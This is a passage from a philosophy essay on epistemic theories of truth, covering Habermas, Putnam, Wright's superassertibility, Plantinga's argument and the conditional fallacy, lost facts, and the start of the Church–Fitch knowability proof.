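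The last two rules concern people's lives outside the discussion as well as in it. A junior doctor may have as much time to speak at a meeting as her professor, but she will still keep quiet about her doubts if he decides whether she keeps her job. The rules also remove time pressure, since there is no deadline and anyone may reopen a question. Only what Habermas called the unforced force of the better argument is left to change people's minds.

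The German philosopher Karl-Otto Apel, a colleague of Habermas, defended a similar theory in the same years and took it more directly from Peirce. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pragmatism* (2008) notes that Peirce's community of inquirers is potentially infinite. Apel turned this into an unlimited communication community of all beings who can argue, and held that a claim is true if and only if such a community would agree on it. He added that nobody can argue against this ideal without relying on it, because anyone who offers reasons already treats others as entitled to judge them. This is a good point about what arguing commits people to, but it does not show that truth consists in the others' verdict.

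The heart specialists could be in an ideal speech situation on the day before the trial. They would have no reason to fear the professor or the manufacturer, and they could talk for as long as they liked. But the rules govern only who may speak and how, so the specialists would still not have the trial's results. They might all sincerely agree that the drug saves lives, for the same good reasons as before.

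Habermas's best answer is that any participant may object that nobody has tested the drug directly. People with unlimited time would then test it before agreeing. But then the trial corrects the mistake, and equality helps only by letting somebody ask for one. If nobody thinks to ask, a perfectly fair discussion ends in a false conclusion. John Pollock's ideal warrant had the same gap, since it perfected people's reasoning without giving them new evidence.

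### Wright's superassertibility

In *Truth and Objectivity* (1992), Wright did without an ideal end point. His term for the property that replaces it is "superassertible". Where it serves as truth, the definition is:

*A claim is true if and only if people could reach some body of information that justifies it, and it would stay justified however closely they examined that information and however much they added to it.*

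Fuhrmann (2004), in *The Truth According to James*, makes this more exact. A body of information stably warrants a claim if it justifies the claim and so does every body of information that people could reach from it by adding relevant evidence. A claim is superassertible if people could reach at least one body of information that stably warrants it. Such a body can be finite and ordinary, so nobody needs to have all the evidence. Fuhrmann argues that William James already had this idea when he described the "absolutely" true as what no further evidence would ever alter.

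Wright's inquirers can be anyone investigating the actual world, with only the information they could gather there. He gives no rules against force or bias, because close enough scrutiny would expose a distorted result. Lack of time is not a problem either, since added information counts however late it comes.

The drug example suits Wright's definition well. The specialists' information justified their claim, but adding the trial result would have removed that justification. Their claim was therefore not superassertible, even before anyone thought of the trial. Putnam needs a list of good conditions, which the specialists could have got wrong. On Wright's definition, the trial counts against the claim whether or not anyone expected it to be relevant.

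A definition of truth must also respect the rule that "p" is true if and only if p. Fuhrmann derives the rule from three assumptions: whatever is the case could be known, whatever could be known is superassertible, and a claim and its denial are never both superassertible. If p, then p could be known, so p is superassertible. Conversely, if p is superassertible, its denial is not, so the denial could not be known and is not the case. Concluding that p then requires assuming that a claim holds whenever its denial does not, which people who give up the law of excluded middle cannot take for granted.

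The assumption that whatever is the case could be known is the most controversial of the three. Wright does not make it for every subject, so he regards superassertibility as a suitable account of truth only for some subjects.

The assumption that a claim and its denial are never both superassertible can fail too. The lasting verdict on the last fragment of mortar from Ruth's bridge depends on which laboratory tests it, so "the bridge was built before 1800" and its denial would both be superassertible. Wright can reply that closer scrutiny would cover the laboratories' methods and reveal which was faulty. It usually would, but if the fault had left no sign, the definition would make both claims true.

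### Empty or open to error

In 1990 the American philosopher Donald Davidson suspected that anyone who spelled out ideal conditions would face a dilemma. Either the conditions would leave room for error, or they would be so ideal that they no longer had anything to do with human abilities. The second possibility is easiest to see if we define ideal conditions as those in which people accept every truth and nothing false. The definition then becomes:

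*A claim is true if and only if people who accept all truths and no falsehoods would accept it.*

Wright points out that if good conditions are "whatever it takes" to get the facts right, then even the most extreme realist can accept the definition of truth as what people would agree on under good conditions. The definition therefore explains nothing. Applied to the heart specialists' drug, it means only that the drug saves lives if and only if people who are right about the drug would say so.

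The best reply is to describe the conditions without mentioning truth, as Putnam did for the chair. Wright usefully adds that the description must start from our ordinary understanding of what it takes to judge the kind of claim in question. It may include new sources of error that science discovers, but it must not appeal to "whatever it takes to be right". A description that requires good light, good eyesight and a clear head meets this standard, and it isn't trivial, because a person in a dark room doesn't satisfy it.

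Putnam's description of good conditions, however, itself relies on truth. It requires that there be nothing wrong with his eyesight, and an optician checks eyesight by finding out whether patients can read the letters that are really on the chart. So the account of truth for chairs relies on truths about letters, and a similar account for letters would rely on truths about something else. Putnam accepted this. He said that he was not offering a definition, and that we cannot, for example, describe good conditions for judging moral claims without using moral language. A circular explanation can still be informative, as when buying and selling are each explained through the other, but this one does not tell us what truth is in general.

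Suppose we can independently describe the conditions for judging the drug, and they require five large trials by separate teams with no stake in the result. If a drug that does nothing has a one in forty chance of looking beneficial in any one trial, it will look beneficial in all five about once in a hundred million times. A doctor can reasonably ignore that chance, but a definition of truth has to be right even in the unlucky case, and this one would make it true that a useless drug saves lives. Adding more conditions would make such cases rarer but wouldn't rule them out.

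The philosopher Timothy Williamson raised a related worry with Wright. Just as an expert cyclist may sometimes fall off for no discoverable reason, people in the best conditions may sometimes misjudge what is in front of them. Wright replied that, if so, the definition should refer to what people would judge in the great majority of cases. This change allows for occasional errors, but it does not help when the evidence itself is misleading, because then most people who judge by it will be wrong.

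Wright's definition suggests keeping the list of evidence open as a better reply. If five trials make a useless drug look effective, a sixth or a sixtieth will almost certainly show that it isn't, so the claim that it works was not superassertible. But we then have to specify which additions count. Counting only those that bring people closer to the truth makes the definition circular again, while counting all of them lets in dishonest evidence. Enough forged trials could make it unreasonable, for a while, to believe that the harmful drug is harmful, and that true claim would then fail to be superassertible.

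Wright requires only that *some* body of information support the claim whatever is added to it, so he can choose one that already includes proof that the trials are forgeries. But people could produce endless other forgeries, and no finite body of information contains an answer to each of them in advance. Inquirers would need a way to tell honest evidence from dishonest, and the definition does not provide one.

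Putnam also tried to show that the most extreme kind of hidden error makes no sense. Sankey describes Putnam's story of an evil scientist who keeps a person's brain alive in a vat while a computer gives it the experiences of a normal life. All the person's evidence would be misleading, however long they inquired. Putnam argued that the word "vat", as such a brain uses it, has no connection with real vats and at most refers to vats in its computer-made experience. So if we are brains in vats, our sentence "we are brains in vats" is false.

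The argument is ingenious, but it does not adequately support the convergence definition. Someone whose brain the scientist removed last week learned the word "vat" from real vats and can still use it to refer to them. The heart specialists are talking about a real drug and real deaths, and nothing about the meanings of their words prevents them all from being wrong about the drug after meeting every condition on a list.

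This objection applies most strongly to definitions with fixed conditions, such as Habermas's four rules. It applies least to Wright's definition because that doesn't depend on any particular set of conditions, though it still needs an account of good evidence.

### Why Putnam and Habermas gave up the definition

Critics pressed Putnam to state his definition exactly, and in 1982 Alvin Plantinga argued that any definition of truth in terms of ideal conditions implies that those conditions already exist. By 1990 Putnam was claiming only that we have no notion of truth that "totally outruns the possibility of justification". Wright takes the vagueness of this claim as a sign that no exact version satisfied Putnam. Sankey notes that Putnam's autobiography appears to date his change of mind to a conference in St Andrews in 1990.

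Putnam explained his new view in the Dewey Lectures, published in 1994. His example was Lizzie Borden, whom an American jury had acquitted in 1893 of murdering her father and stepmother. He said it may be true that she killed them even if nobody can ever establish it. If it is true, it is true only because she killed them. We understand the claim because we can conceive of things happening that we cannot verify.

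Putnam also found a fault in his reason for defining truth by good conditions. He had thought it mysterious how our words could refer to things outside our minds, and he had hoped to avoid the mystery by explaining truth through justification. But good conditions, such as being in a study with the lights on, are themselves states of the world outside our minds. If it is mysterious how we can talk about chairs, it is just as mysterious how we can talk about good conditions for seeing them.

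Putnam replaced the definition with what he called natural realism, which *Putnam's Natural Realism and Its Problems* (Szubka, 2024) identifies as the last phase of his work. On this view, people perceive chairs themselves, not images that stand between them and the chairs, and a claim about a chair can be true whether or not anyone is able to check it. Putnam did not return to metaphysical realism, because he still rejected the ideas of a fixed collection of objects and a single relation of correspondence.

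Wright thinks that Putnam gave up more than he needed to. Putnam's definition implied only that people in good conditions would have judged correctly, not that we can get into those conditions now, and somebody in the Bordens' house could have seen who did the killing. This defence is fair in the Borden case but less convincing for another of Putnam's examples, that there are no intelligent extraterrestrials, which nobody could observe from any one place. Wright suggests that the relevant conditions would include a thorough theory of how intelligent life arises and knowledge of how matter is distributed in the universe. But people might have both, conclude that intelligent life elsewhere is extremely unlikely, and be wrong because it arose once anyway.

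In the 1990s Habermas changed his mind and accepted that a claim may be false even when people have justified it as well as possible. He announced the change in a 1996 essay on Richard Rorty and developed it in Habermas (2003), *Truth and Justification*, first published in German in 1999. Any discussion takes place among particular people at a particular time, and later arguments may overturn its result. Imagining a last discussion that no argument could overturn does not help much, as his former assistant Albrecht Wellmer had pointed out. People who had reached final agreement on everything would no longer need to argue or explain themselves, so this supposed ideal of communication would end communication.

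Habermas also came to regret the phrase "ideal speech situation". In a published conversation with Demmerling and Krüger, he called it misleading because it makes a presupposition sound like a thing. He still held that people who argue seriously have to assume that the better argument will prevail, although in practice it often does not. The four rules therefore still describe what people take for granted when they argue, but they are no longer part of a definition of truth.

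In Habermas's later theory, truth has a role in action as well as in argument. A nurse who gives a patient the heart drug takes it as true that the drug works. If patients start to die, doctors stop relying on that claim and argue about it as a hypothesis that needs reasons. Once they have answered every objection they know of, they are entitled to act on their conclusion again. People may therefore stop arguing once they agree, but whether the drug works depends on a world that is the same for everyone.

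Habermas asks how the world can exist independently of our descriptions when we can reach it only through language. Italia, in *Strengths and Weaknesses of Habermas' Pragmatic Realism*, finds his answer unsatisfactory and recommends treating objectivity as a matter of degree.

Habermas kept his consensus theory for morality. As *Kantian Pragmatism and Truth* (2020) observes, the theory had never been only about truth. He still held that a moral norm is right if everyone it affects would accept it in a fair discussion, because he thought there is no independent world of moral facts that the discussion could get wrong. On his later view, the heart specialists who agreed under perfect conditions could still be wrong about the drug, but people who agreed under perfect conditions about how to treat one another could not be wrong in the same way.

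### What Misak keeps

Cheryl Misak avoids the phrase "ideal conditions" and speaks instead of beliefs that would survive if people inquired as far as they fruitfully could. She therefore doesn't have to describe a perfect discussion or a complete body of evidence, and doesn't face the question of whether such conditions are circular or still leave room for error. The word "fruitfully" would raise the same question if she were defining truth, but she is describing what people commit themselves to when they assert something.

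This is enough to explain what was wrong with the specialists' belief and why they should have wanted a trial. By saying that the drug saves lives, they committed themselves to expecting it to pass a proper test. If they had refused to look at the results, they would not have been taking their own assertion seriously. Misak thus keeps the distinction between what everyone accepts and what is true without having to say under what circumstances the two would coincide.

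Misak also keeps Putnam's and Habermas's aim of treating moral claims as open to reasons. People who assert that a law is unjust commit themselves to their claim holding up against further experience and argument, including those of people very unlike themselves. *Truth, Politics, Morality* (2000) defends democracy on the basis of this commitment, since people who silence their opponents lose evidence that might show their own views are wrong.

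## The argument that ideal conditions would have to exist already

The American philosopher Alvin Plantinga presented this argument in 1982 in "How to Be an Anti-Realist", his presidential address to the American Philosophical Association. An anti-realist, in his sense, holds that a claim is true if and only if rational people would accept it under ideal conditions. Putnam's definition was his main target, but other views have the same form. Michael Rea's *Theism and Epistemic Truth-Equivalences* (2000) lists several, including Peirce's final opinion, James's account of truth and Wright's superassertibility.

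According to the definition, the claim "Conditions are ideal" is true if people would accept it under ideal conditions. They would accept it, because it would be true under those conditions, and people in ideal conditions accept whatever is true. The definition therefore implies that conditions are ideal now. Nobody thinks they are, since there are archives that no one has read and drugs that no one has tested.

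Plantinga's argument resembles that of a beggar who claims to be rich because, if he were rich, he would believe it. The beggar's argument fails because what he would believe if he were rich has no bearing on how much money he has. Anti-realists cannot dismiss Plantinga's argument so easily, because their definition makes what people would believe under ideal conditions decide what is true now.

### The argument in steps

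The version below follows Brogaard and Salerno (2005), in *Anti-realism, Theism and the Conditional Fallacy*, with a few of their steps merged. It uses these symbols:

- *p* stands for any claim.
- *Q* is the claim that ideal conditions obtain.
- B(*p*) means that rational, suitably placed inquirers believe *p*.
- → is the plain "if … then", which is false only when the first part is true and the second false.
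- ↔ means "if and only if".
- □ means "necessarily", that is, in every possible situation.
- □→ means "if this were so, that would be so".

The steps are:

1. □(*p* ↔ (*Q* □→ B(*p*))), for every claim *p*. This is the definition of truth. It leaves out the word "true" because *p* is true if and only if *p*.
2. □(*Q* ↔ (*Q* □→ B(*Q*))). Whatever holds for every claim holds for *Q*.
3. Suppose *Q*.
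4. *Q* □→ B(*Q*). This follows from 2 and 3, reading "if and only if" from left to right.
5. B(*Q*). If one thing would be so given another, and the other is so, then the first is so too.
6. *Q* → B(*Q*). We supposed *Q* and reached B(*Q*), so we may drop the supposition and assert the "if … then".
7. □(*Q* → B(*Q*)). Step 6 depends only on step 2, which is necessary, and whatever follows from necessary truths alone is necessary.
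8. *Q* □→ B(*Q*). If no possible situation has *Q* without B(*Q*), then B(*Q*) would be so if *Q* were.
9. *Q*. This follows from 2 and 8, reading "if and only if" from right to left.
10. □*Q*. What is necessary is necessarily necessary, so step 7 holds in every possible situation, and we can repeat steps 8 and 9 in each of them.

The definition requires people in ideal conditions to accept every truth. Steps 3 to 7 derive from this that they would notice their conditions were ideal, so the argument does not assume it.

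Some philosophers reject the rule behind step 10, which belongs to a system of logic called S4. Wright observes that rejecting it hardly helps the anti-realist, because step 9 is already bad enough. Giving up the law of excluded middle, as Peirce did for some questions, doesn't help either, because Brogaard and Salerno's version of the argument, unlike Plantinga's, doesn't rely on that kind of classical logic.

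Plantinga needs a longer argument because a "would" sentence, unlike a plain "if … then" sentence, is not automatically true when its if-clause is false. "If you had dropped the glass, it would have turned to gold" is not true just because you didn't drop it. A blog post, *Plantinga on Antirealism* (2013), gives a shorter proof that depends on treating the two alike. It argues that if there is no ideal community of inquirers, then "if there were one, it would accept *p*" is automatically true whatever *p* is, so every claim and its denial would be true.

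Plantinga concluded that we should believe in God, not that anti-realism is false. If ideal conditions necessarily exist, somebody must always be in them, and human beings plainly are not. According to the closing passage of his address, quoted by the blogger exapologist (2009), necessarily, a claim is true if and only if God believes it. This version avoids the argument because it refers to what God does believe, not to what anyone would believe. However, Brogaard and Salerno think it is a mistake to draw a lesson about God from this fault, since it also occurs in definitions unrelated to truth.

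### The conditional fallacy

Suppose we define the inside of a fridge as dark if and only if anyone who opened the door to look would see that it was dark. Opening the door switches on the light, so nobody would see that it was dark, and the definition implies that a closed fridge is always lit inside. In 1978 Robert Shope called this kind of mistake the conditional fallacy. It occurs when we define a fact by what would happen under some condition, but the condition would change the fact.

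Brogaard and Salerno give an example from the theory of knowledge. On one theory, I know something if and only if I justifiably believe it and no truth would take away my justification if I justifiably believed that truth too. Suppose it is raining in Lima and I have never thought about the weather there. I know that I have no belief that it is raining there. But if I justifiably believed it was raining, I would no longer be justified in thinking that I had no such belief. So the theory implies, absurdly, that I don't know that I lack the belief.

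Wright explains why the fallacy damages a definition of truth. Suppose a claim is true but would become false if people examined it under ideal conditions. Since the claim is true, the definition implies that people in ideal conditions would believe it. But the claim would be false in those conditions, so they would be wrong, which the definition was supposed to rule out.

The claim "No one is investigating anything" would be true on a night when everybody in the world was asleep. But anyone who investigated it that night would make it false, and so could not correctly accept it. Defenders of the definition can reply by specifying a time in the claim. When people wake up, they can find out that nobody was investigating anything at three o'clock. Wright makes a similar point about "Somebody is standing behind you". When you turn round to check, the person is no longer behind you, but you have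 still checked the claim.

Adding dates to claims does not help with claims about all of time. It seems possible for the universe to have contained no minds, in which case "No one ever investigates anything" would have been true. But no investigator could correctly accept this claim at any date. The definition therefore implies that a universe without minds is impossible.

"Human inquiry will end one day" is a more worrying example because it is probably true. Peirce's 1901 account defines truth by what people would believe if they studied forever, but in that case inquiry would never end. So either these inquirers would believe something false, or it isn't true that inquiry will end. Nobody should be able to prove from a definition of truth that humanity will go on investigating forever.

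Some claims that are not about inquiry also cause trouble for the convergence definition. Suppose the village history society keeps the last fragment of mortar from Ruth's bridge in a locked case, and nobody will ever dissolve it. If inquirers had all the evidence, they would have dissolved the fragment to date it, so they would not accept "Nobody will ever dissolve this fragment". The definition therefore implies that this true claim is not true.

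The same fault affects some versions of the coherence theory, the theory that truth is a matter of beliefs fitting together. Wright's *Truth: A Traditional Debate Reviewed* (1998) gives the example of a version that defines truth as what someone with a complete and perfectly coherent set of beliefs would believe. That definition cannot account for the truth that nobody has such a set.

### Separate conditions for each claim

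Brogaard and Salerno think Plantinga's argument depends on an ambiguity. "Ideal conditions" may mean a single set of conditions in which people could judge every claim, or different conditions for each claim. Putnam meant different conditions for each, and Brogaard and Salerno also find this reading more plausible, since it's hard to imagine human beings who are perfectly placed to judge everything at once. They add that if the ideal inquirers are superhuman, it is no surprise that the definition leads to something like God.

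Plantinga's argument does not work as it stands if each claim has its own ideal conditions. Step 2 is then only the claim that *Q* is true if and only if people would believe it under the conditions ideal for judging *Q*, and these may not be the conditions that *Q* describes. So supposing *Q* at step 3 no longer gives B(*Q*) at step 5.

Wright doubts that this solves the problem. He asks whether Putnam's conditions for judging that there is a chair in the study are also the ideal conditions for judging that you are in the study with the lights on, good eyesight and a clear mind. If they are, we can run Plantinga's argument on that longer claim and prove that you are in the study, wherever you are. Wright challenges the reader to name a further condition that matters for the longer claim but not for the claim about the chair. An eye test seems to be one, since good eyesight lets you see a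 chair but doesn't tell you that your eyesight is good. But the anti-realist needs such a difference in every case, because a single exception would be enough for Plantinga's argument to work.

Brogaard and Salerno point out that the anti-realist needs even more than Wright asks for. The argument works for any claim that has to be true whenever conditions are ideal for judging it, even if it is not the claim that those conditions obtain. Call the claim *p* and its ideal conditions *C*. Suppose *C* obtains. Then *p* is true, so by the definition people would believe *p* under *C*, and since *C* obtains, they do believe it. So people always believe *p* when *C* obtains. By the definition, that is enough to make *p* true, even if *C* does not obtain.

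Rea had already argued that one such claim is "Some person or community has all the evidence needed to judge every claim". He thinks that ideal conditions for judging it would include infallible evidence for or against it. But he argues that anyone with infallible evidence about this claim must have all the evidence needed to judge every claim, and then the claim is true. So it must be true whenever conditions are ideal for judging it, and by the argument just given it is true now. Whoever has all this evidence is ideally placed to judge everything, and would therefore believe all truths and nothing false. Rea calls the view that there is necessarily such an all-knowing person or community, and that some rational being exists necessarily, "near-theism".

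The weak point in Rea's argument is its demand for infallible evidence. We have very good evidence that nobody has all the evidence, since nobody has counted the leaves on every tree, and Putnam asked only for conditions that were good enough. Brogaard and Salerno note that an anti-realist could reject Rea's demand or the classical logic that Rea also relies on.

They offer a simpler example, the claim "Conditions are ideal for finding out whether some claim is true". If conditions are ideal for judging this claim, then they are ideal for judging at least one claim, so this claim is true. The definition therefore implies that the claim is necessarily true. This means that in every possible situation somebody is in a position to find something out, so there could not have been a universe without inquirers. The argument works whatever "ideal" means, and would work just as well with "good enough"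 in its place.

Brogaard and Salerno argue that their conclusion rules out a universe without minds, along with any facts about its rocks and stars. One might think it harmless if it ruled out only true sentences in such a universe, because only sentences are true and there are no sentences without speakers.

Their conclusion is still less startling than Plantinga's. Somebody is already in a position to find something out, so only the word "necessarily" is objectionable. They reach this conclusion by the S4 rule, although they criticise Rea for relying on that rule when it is so controversial in this context. But a definition of truth ought to apply to every possible situation, and the sentence "No one ever investigates anything" causes trouble when we apply the definition to a universe without minds.

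### Conditions that could not obtain

An anti-realist may object to step 8 instead. If *Q* is impossible, "necessarily, if *Q* then B(*Q*)" is true only because *Q* holds in no possible situation. This does not obviously tell us what people would believe if *Q* did hold. The objection is natural, because if arguments never run out, nobody could have heard them all.

The outcome depends on how we treat "would" sentences with impossible if-clauses. On the treatment that Lewis preferred, they are all true, which makes step 8 valid. But the definition then makes every claim true along with its denial, because people in impossible conditions would believe any claim at all. If all such sentences are false, no claim is true and no denial is true either, which is no better. The anti-realist must therefore hold that some are true and others false. This is reasonable, since "If nine were an even number,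 it would be divisible by two" seems true and "If nine were an even number, it would be purple" does not.

The objection may save the anti-realist from Plantinga's argument, although truth would then depend on what people would believe in conditions that could not exist. It does not help with Brogaard and Salerno's example, because the conditions in it are possible. You are probably in them now, since you can tell that you are in a position to find something out. Brogaard and Salerno conclude that, without a massive revision of logic, every analysis of truth in terms of what people would believe commits some version of the conditional fallacy.

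### Wright's restricted equivalence

The anti-realist could claim only that people would believe every truth in ideal conditions, not that everything they would believe is true. This blocks step 9, but Wright objects that it would allow an ideal theory to be false, which goes against the spirit of pragmatism. The weaker claim also doesn't avoid the conditional fallacy, because if "Conditions will never be ideal" is true, people in ideal conditions would still have to believe it. Referring to what people would *mostly* believe doesn't help either, since most people in ideal conditions would reject that sentence too.

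Wright's own proposal starts from the idea of an all-knowing being. Such a being would believe exactly the claims that would be true if it existed, and these may differ from the claims that are true now. For example, it would not believe "There is no all-knowing being", whether or not that claim is true now. So it is a mistake, though it seems obvious, to say that a claim is true if and only if an all-knowing being would believe it if there were one. This principle has the same form as the anti-realist's definition, so we could use Plantinga's argument to prove from it that an all-knowing being exists. Nobody should be able to prove that merely by explaining what "all-knowing" means.

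Wright makes the same correction to the anti-realist's definition:

*If people examined a claim in good enough conditions, it would be true if and only if they believed it.*

The equivalence now applies only where the conditions hold. For the fridge, the corresponding statement is that if someone opened the door, the inside would be dark if and only if they saw that it was dark. This is true and has no absurd consequences. Applied to "Conditions will never be ideal", Wright's statement implies only that if conditions were ideal, this claim would be false and people would not believe it. Wright also uses the restricted equivalence to solve a well-known paradox about truths that nobody will ever believe.

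Wright thinks the restricted equivalence keeps what mattered most to Putnam, who objected to the idea that a theory might pass every test we could give it and still be false. If people examined a theory that passed every such test, and did so in good enough conditions, they would accept it, and by the restricted equivalence they would be right.

But Wright acknowledges that the restricted equivalence is not a definition of truth. We cannot learn from the statement about the fridge whether it is dark when the door is shut. Similarly, we can learn from Wright's statement when claims would be true if people examined them properly, but not what makes them true when nobody does. This seems not to matter for the length of a table, because measuring a table does not change its length. We could define truth for claims like this by what people would believe, if we had a way to identify such claims.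 But they are the claims that would stay true, or stay false, if people examined them, so a definition that relied on this description would be circular.

### Which versions survive

The argument refutes Habermas's 1973 definition of truth, which uses the same ideal speech situation for every claim. Suppose a tyrant controls all discussion in a country. The claim "Everyone here can speak freely and equally" would be true in an ideal speech situation, so the participants would agree to it. Habermas's definition therefore makes the claim true now, even though the tyrant's subjects cannot speak freely.

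| Version | Effect of the argument |
|---|---|
| People *would* agree under one set of ideal conditions for all claims (Habermas in 1973; the convergence definition, if "all the evidence" means everything there is to know) | Plantinga's argument refutes it. |
| People *would* agree under conditions suited to each claim (Putnam in 1990; the convergence definition, if "all the evidence" means all that bears on the claim) | It escapes Plantinga's original argument but fails for claims that inquiry would make true or false. |
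| People *will* agree (Peirce in 1878) | The argument does not apply, because this version has no "would". |
| Wright's restricted equivalence | It survives but does not define truth. |
| Superassertibility, for some subjects only | It survives where inquiry does not affect the facts. |
| Accounts of what speakers commit themselves to or hope for (Misak, Hookway) | They survive, because they do not claim that truth and agreement are equivalent. |

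The "will" version avoids the argument, but it still has difficulty with claims that nobody ever investigates. The blog post on Plantinga suggests a similar definition, on which a claim is true if and only if an ideal community exists and accepts the claim. This would also avoid the argument, but if no such community exists, nothing is true, including the claim that none exists.

Rea includes superassertibility among the views that tie truth to what people would believe, but Wright defines it by what someone could justify by investigating the world "as it actually is". These words rule out mistakes like the one about the fridge, because the investigator has to find out about the fridge as it is with the door shut. They are harder to apply to a claim such as "Nobody has ever counted the leaves on this tree", because the only way to investigate the tree thoroughly is to count its leaves, which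 would make the claim false. Wright does not need to settle such cases, since he proposes superassertibility only for subjects that meet certain conditions. His candidates include what is funny and what is right, and investigating whether a joke is funny is much less likely to change the answer.

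## Truths that no inquiry would reach

Counting the leaves on a tree does not change how many there are, so a claim about their number avoids the difficulties Plantinga raised, as long as somebody could still count them. Often nobody can, because the tree has burned or the leaves have rotted. The number is then a lost fact, a fact, usually about the past, that has left no trace from which inquiry could recover it. Peirce raised lost facts as an objection to his own view in *How to Make Our Ideas Clear*, citing forgotten details of history, the lost books of the ancients, and the atoms that might go on colliding after all life has ended.

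His later critics preferred trivial examples, several of which Legg collects. J. J. C. Smart chose the claim that Winston Churchill sneezed twice more than Franklin Roosevelt on a certain date in 1941. Mark Johnston asked about the number of cakes on a particular tray at one moment during a party years ago, and Hartry Field about the number of dinosaurs that have ever existed. Trivial facts make good examples because nobody had reason to record them, and they affected so little else that we can hardly work them out from other evidence.

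Suppose that there were in fact seven cakes on the tray. The objection is then:

1. There was a definite number of cakes on the tray, namely seven.
2. However long people inquired, they would not come to accept that there were seven.
3. So "There were seven cakes on the tray" is true, although inquirers would not come to accept it.
4. So truth is not what inquirers would come to accept.

The conclusion follows, so anyone who keeps the convergence definition has to reject premise 1 or premise 2.

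### Whether we can be sure that a fact is lost

Peirce rejected premise 2. He thought it "unphilosophical" to suppose that a clear question would go unanswered if people carried the investigation far enough. He pointed out that scientists had recently found out what distant stars consist of, and that nobody could guess what they would find out in another ten thousand years, or a million. Elsewhere, in a passage that Legg quotes, he said that the French philosopher Auguste Comte, when asked for an example of something science could never discover, named the chemical composition of the stars, and that somebody invented the spectroscope almost immediately afterwards.

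The real history was slower, as Hearnshaw (2010) recounts in *Auguste Comte's Blunder*. Comte wrote in 1835 that we could determine the shapes, distances, sizes and movements of the stars but would never know how to study their chemistry. In 1859 Gustav Kirchhoff deduced that the sun contains sodium, because certain dark lines in the spectrum of sunlight fall exactly where glowing sodium produces bright lines in the laboratory. By 1864 William Huggins and William Miller had described the spectra of some fifty stars. They reported nine elements in the star Aldebaran, but were wrong about four of them. Astronomers could not measure how much of each element a star contains until the middle of the twentieth century.

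Comte's mistake is a good warning against declaring things undiscoverable, but it differs from the case of the cakes. Starlight was reaching the earth in 1835, and Joseph Fraunhofer had already published studies of its spectrum. Comte underestimated what people could learn from evidence they had. The evidence about the cakes is gone, because the guests have eaten them and forgotten. Smart gave Peirce a similar answer, saying he knew enough, largely from science, to know that nobody could ever settle the question of Churchill's sneezes.

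Klemick makes a better reply, which doesn't depend on being certain about any one case. Peirce's warning shows at most that we should not rule out recovering any particular lost fact, but the convergence definition requires that *all* of them would come to light. Even if each of a thousand lost facts had an independent 99 per cent chance of being recovered, the chance of recovering them all would be about one in 23,000. Peirce himself granted that no number could express how much more is unknown than known. A defender who relies on his reply makes the definition of truth depend on a very optimistic guess about how well traces of lost facts survive.

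### What somebody at the party would have found

Inquirers who start now may be too late to count the cakes, but a guest who looked at the tray would have counted seven, and nothing would have made her give up that figure. William James gave this kind of answer about events in the planet's history that left no evidence. He wrote that the truth of an event means only what any possible knower of it would eventually have to believe. According to Fuhrmann, James was not thinking of time travel but meant that nothing about a past event, as such, rules out evidence of it, and that somebody with this evidence would be justified in believing that the event happened.

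The answer is especially natural for recent and ordinary facts. *Quantum epistemology and constructivism* (2020) gives the example of someone who flips a coin and puts it back in their pocket without looking. Nobody will ever know how it landed, but anyone there could have found out.

This seems the best reply to the problem of lost facts, though it changes the theory considerably. Peirce explained truth by where inquiry leads, and the new version explains it by where inquiry would have led if it had started at the right place and time. To settle how many dinosaurs there were, we have to imagine observers all over the earth for well over a hundred million years, a community of inquirers very unlike any that could exist.

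Specifying which evidence the imagined inquirers should have is also harder than it looks. Someone given a forged photograph of eight cakes would believe there were eight. We can exclude the photograph by allowing only evidence that the party would really have provided, but that evidence depends on how many cakes there were. An extra guest might have eaten one, so the reply must also avoid the conditional fallacy.

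### Whether there is a fact at all

Someone could instead reject premise 1 by saying that there was no definite number of cakes. Peirce wrote in 1905 that a question which opinion would never settle has no true answer, and this commits him to the same view if the number is beyond recovery. In 1885 he had written, more strongly, that "an unknowable reality is nonsense". James rejected this reply, though the philosopher Sidney Hook later attributed it to John Dewey.

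Suppose the guests have forgotten how many cakes there were but all remember that there were fewer than twenty. Inquirers would then accept the claim that there were none, or one, or two, and so on up to nineteen, which makes the claim true on this view. But they would not accept any of its twenty parts, so on this view none of the parts is true. It is very hard to see how there could have been fewer than twenty cakes without there having been some particular number of them.

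The past would also change as evidence disappeared. While the cakes were on the tray, anyone could have counted them, so it was true that there were seven. That would have stopped being true when the last guest forgot. This view violates the ordinary principle, which James accepted, that what is true at one time is true at every time. A murderer could even make it no longer true that he had killed anyone by destroying every trace of his crime.

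A more modest view keeps only the regulative hope that the question has an answer. Lost facts are no objection to this view, since hopes can be disappointed. But the hope doesn't explain what makes it true that there were seven cakes when nobody will find out. Klemick adds that nobody can reasonably hope for something they know to be impossible, so if Smart was right about the sneezes, we should not even hope to find out how many times Churchill sneezed. Anyone who still thinks that he sneezed some definite number of times needs another theory of truth to explain what makes that true.

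### Things that nobody could detect

Johnston went beyond lost facts and described "Enigmas", things we could not possibly detect. He thought we cannot settle by reasoning alone whether any exist, and that no good theory would include them if they did. Well-informed inquirers would presumably conclude that there are none. If Enigmas exist, these inquirers would miss a truth and permanently agree on a falsehood, so both halves of the convergence definition would fail.

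Legg replies that talk of Enigmas is meaningless by Peirce's pragmatic maxim, since by definition they make no difference to anyone's experience.

Part of the objection can be answered without concluding that claims about undetectable things are meaningless. Peirce's inquirers include any species that might take up investigation after us, so something that only such a species could detect would not be a counterexample to his theory. The remaining Enigmas are things that no possible inquirer could detect. Calling claims about them meaningless is less convincing, because the sentence "There is something that nobody could ever detect" uses familiar words in a familiar way, and most people seem to understand it well enough to doubt it. Anyone who doubts Peirce's theory of truth will probably also doubt a theory of meaning so close to it.

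Still, a pragmatist loses little by refusing to talk about Enigmas, since nobody has any reason to believe in one. But the pragmatist can't refuse to talk about the cakes, because the claim that there were seven is meaningful by Peirce's own standard. We know what it is to count cakes on a tray, and counting them would have made a difference to somebody's experience.

### The Church–Fitch result

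In 1963 the American logician Frederic Fitch published a short proof that raises a similar problem even when no evidence has been lost. It requires only a truth that nobody happens to find out, however easily they could have. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitch's Paradox of Knowability* (2002), Fitch learned the argument in 1945 from an anonymous referee, whom scholars identified sixty years later as the logician Alonzo Church. Fitch apparently saw nothing paradoxical in it and used it to protect a definition of value from a kind of conditional fallacy. In the 1970s W. D. Hart and Colin McGinn rediscovered it and took it to refute the view that people could verify every truth.

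Let K(*p*) mean that somebody at some time knows that *p*, and let ◇ mean "it is possible that".

1. If *p*, then ◇K(*p*), for every claim *p*. In other words, for every truth, somebody could know it.
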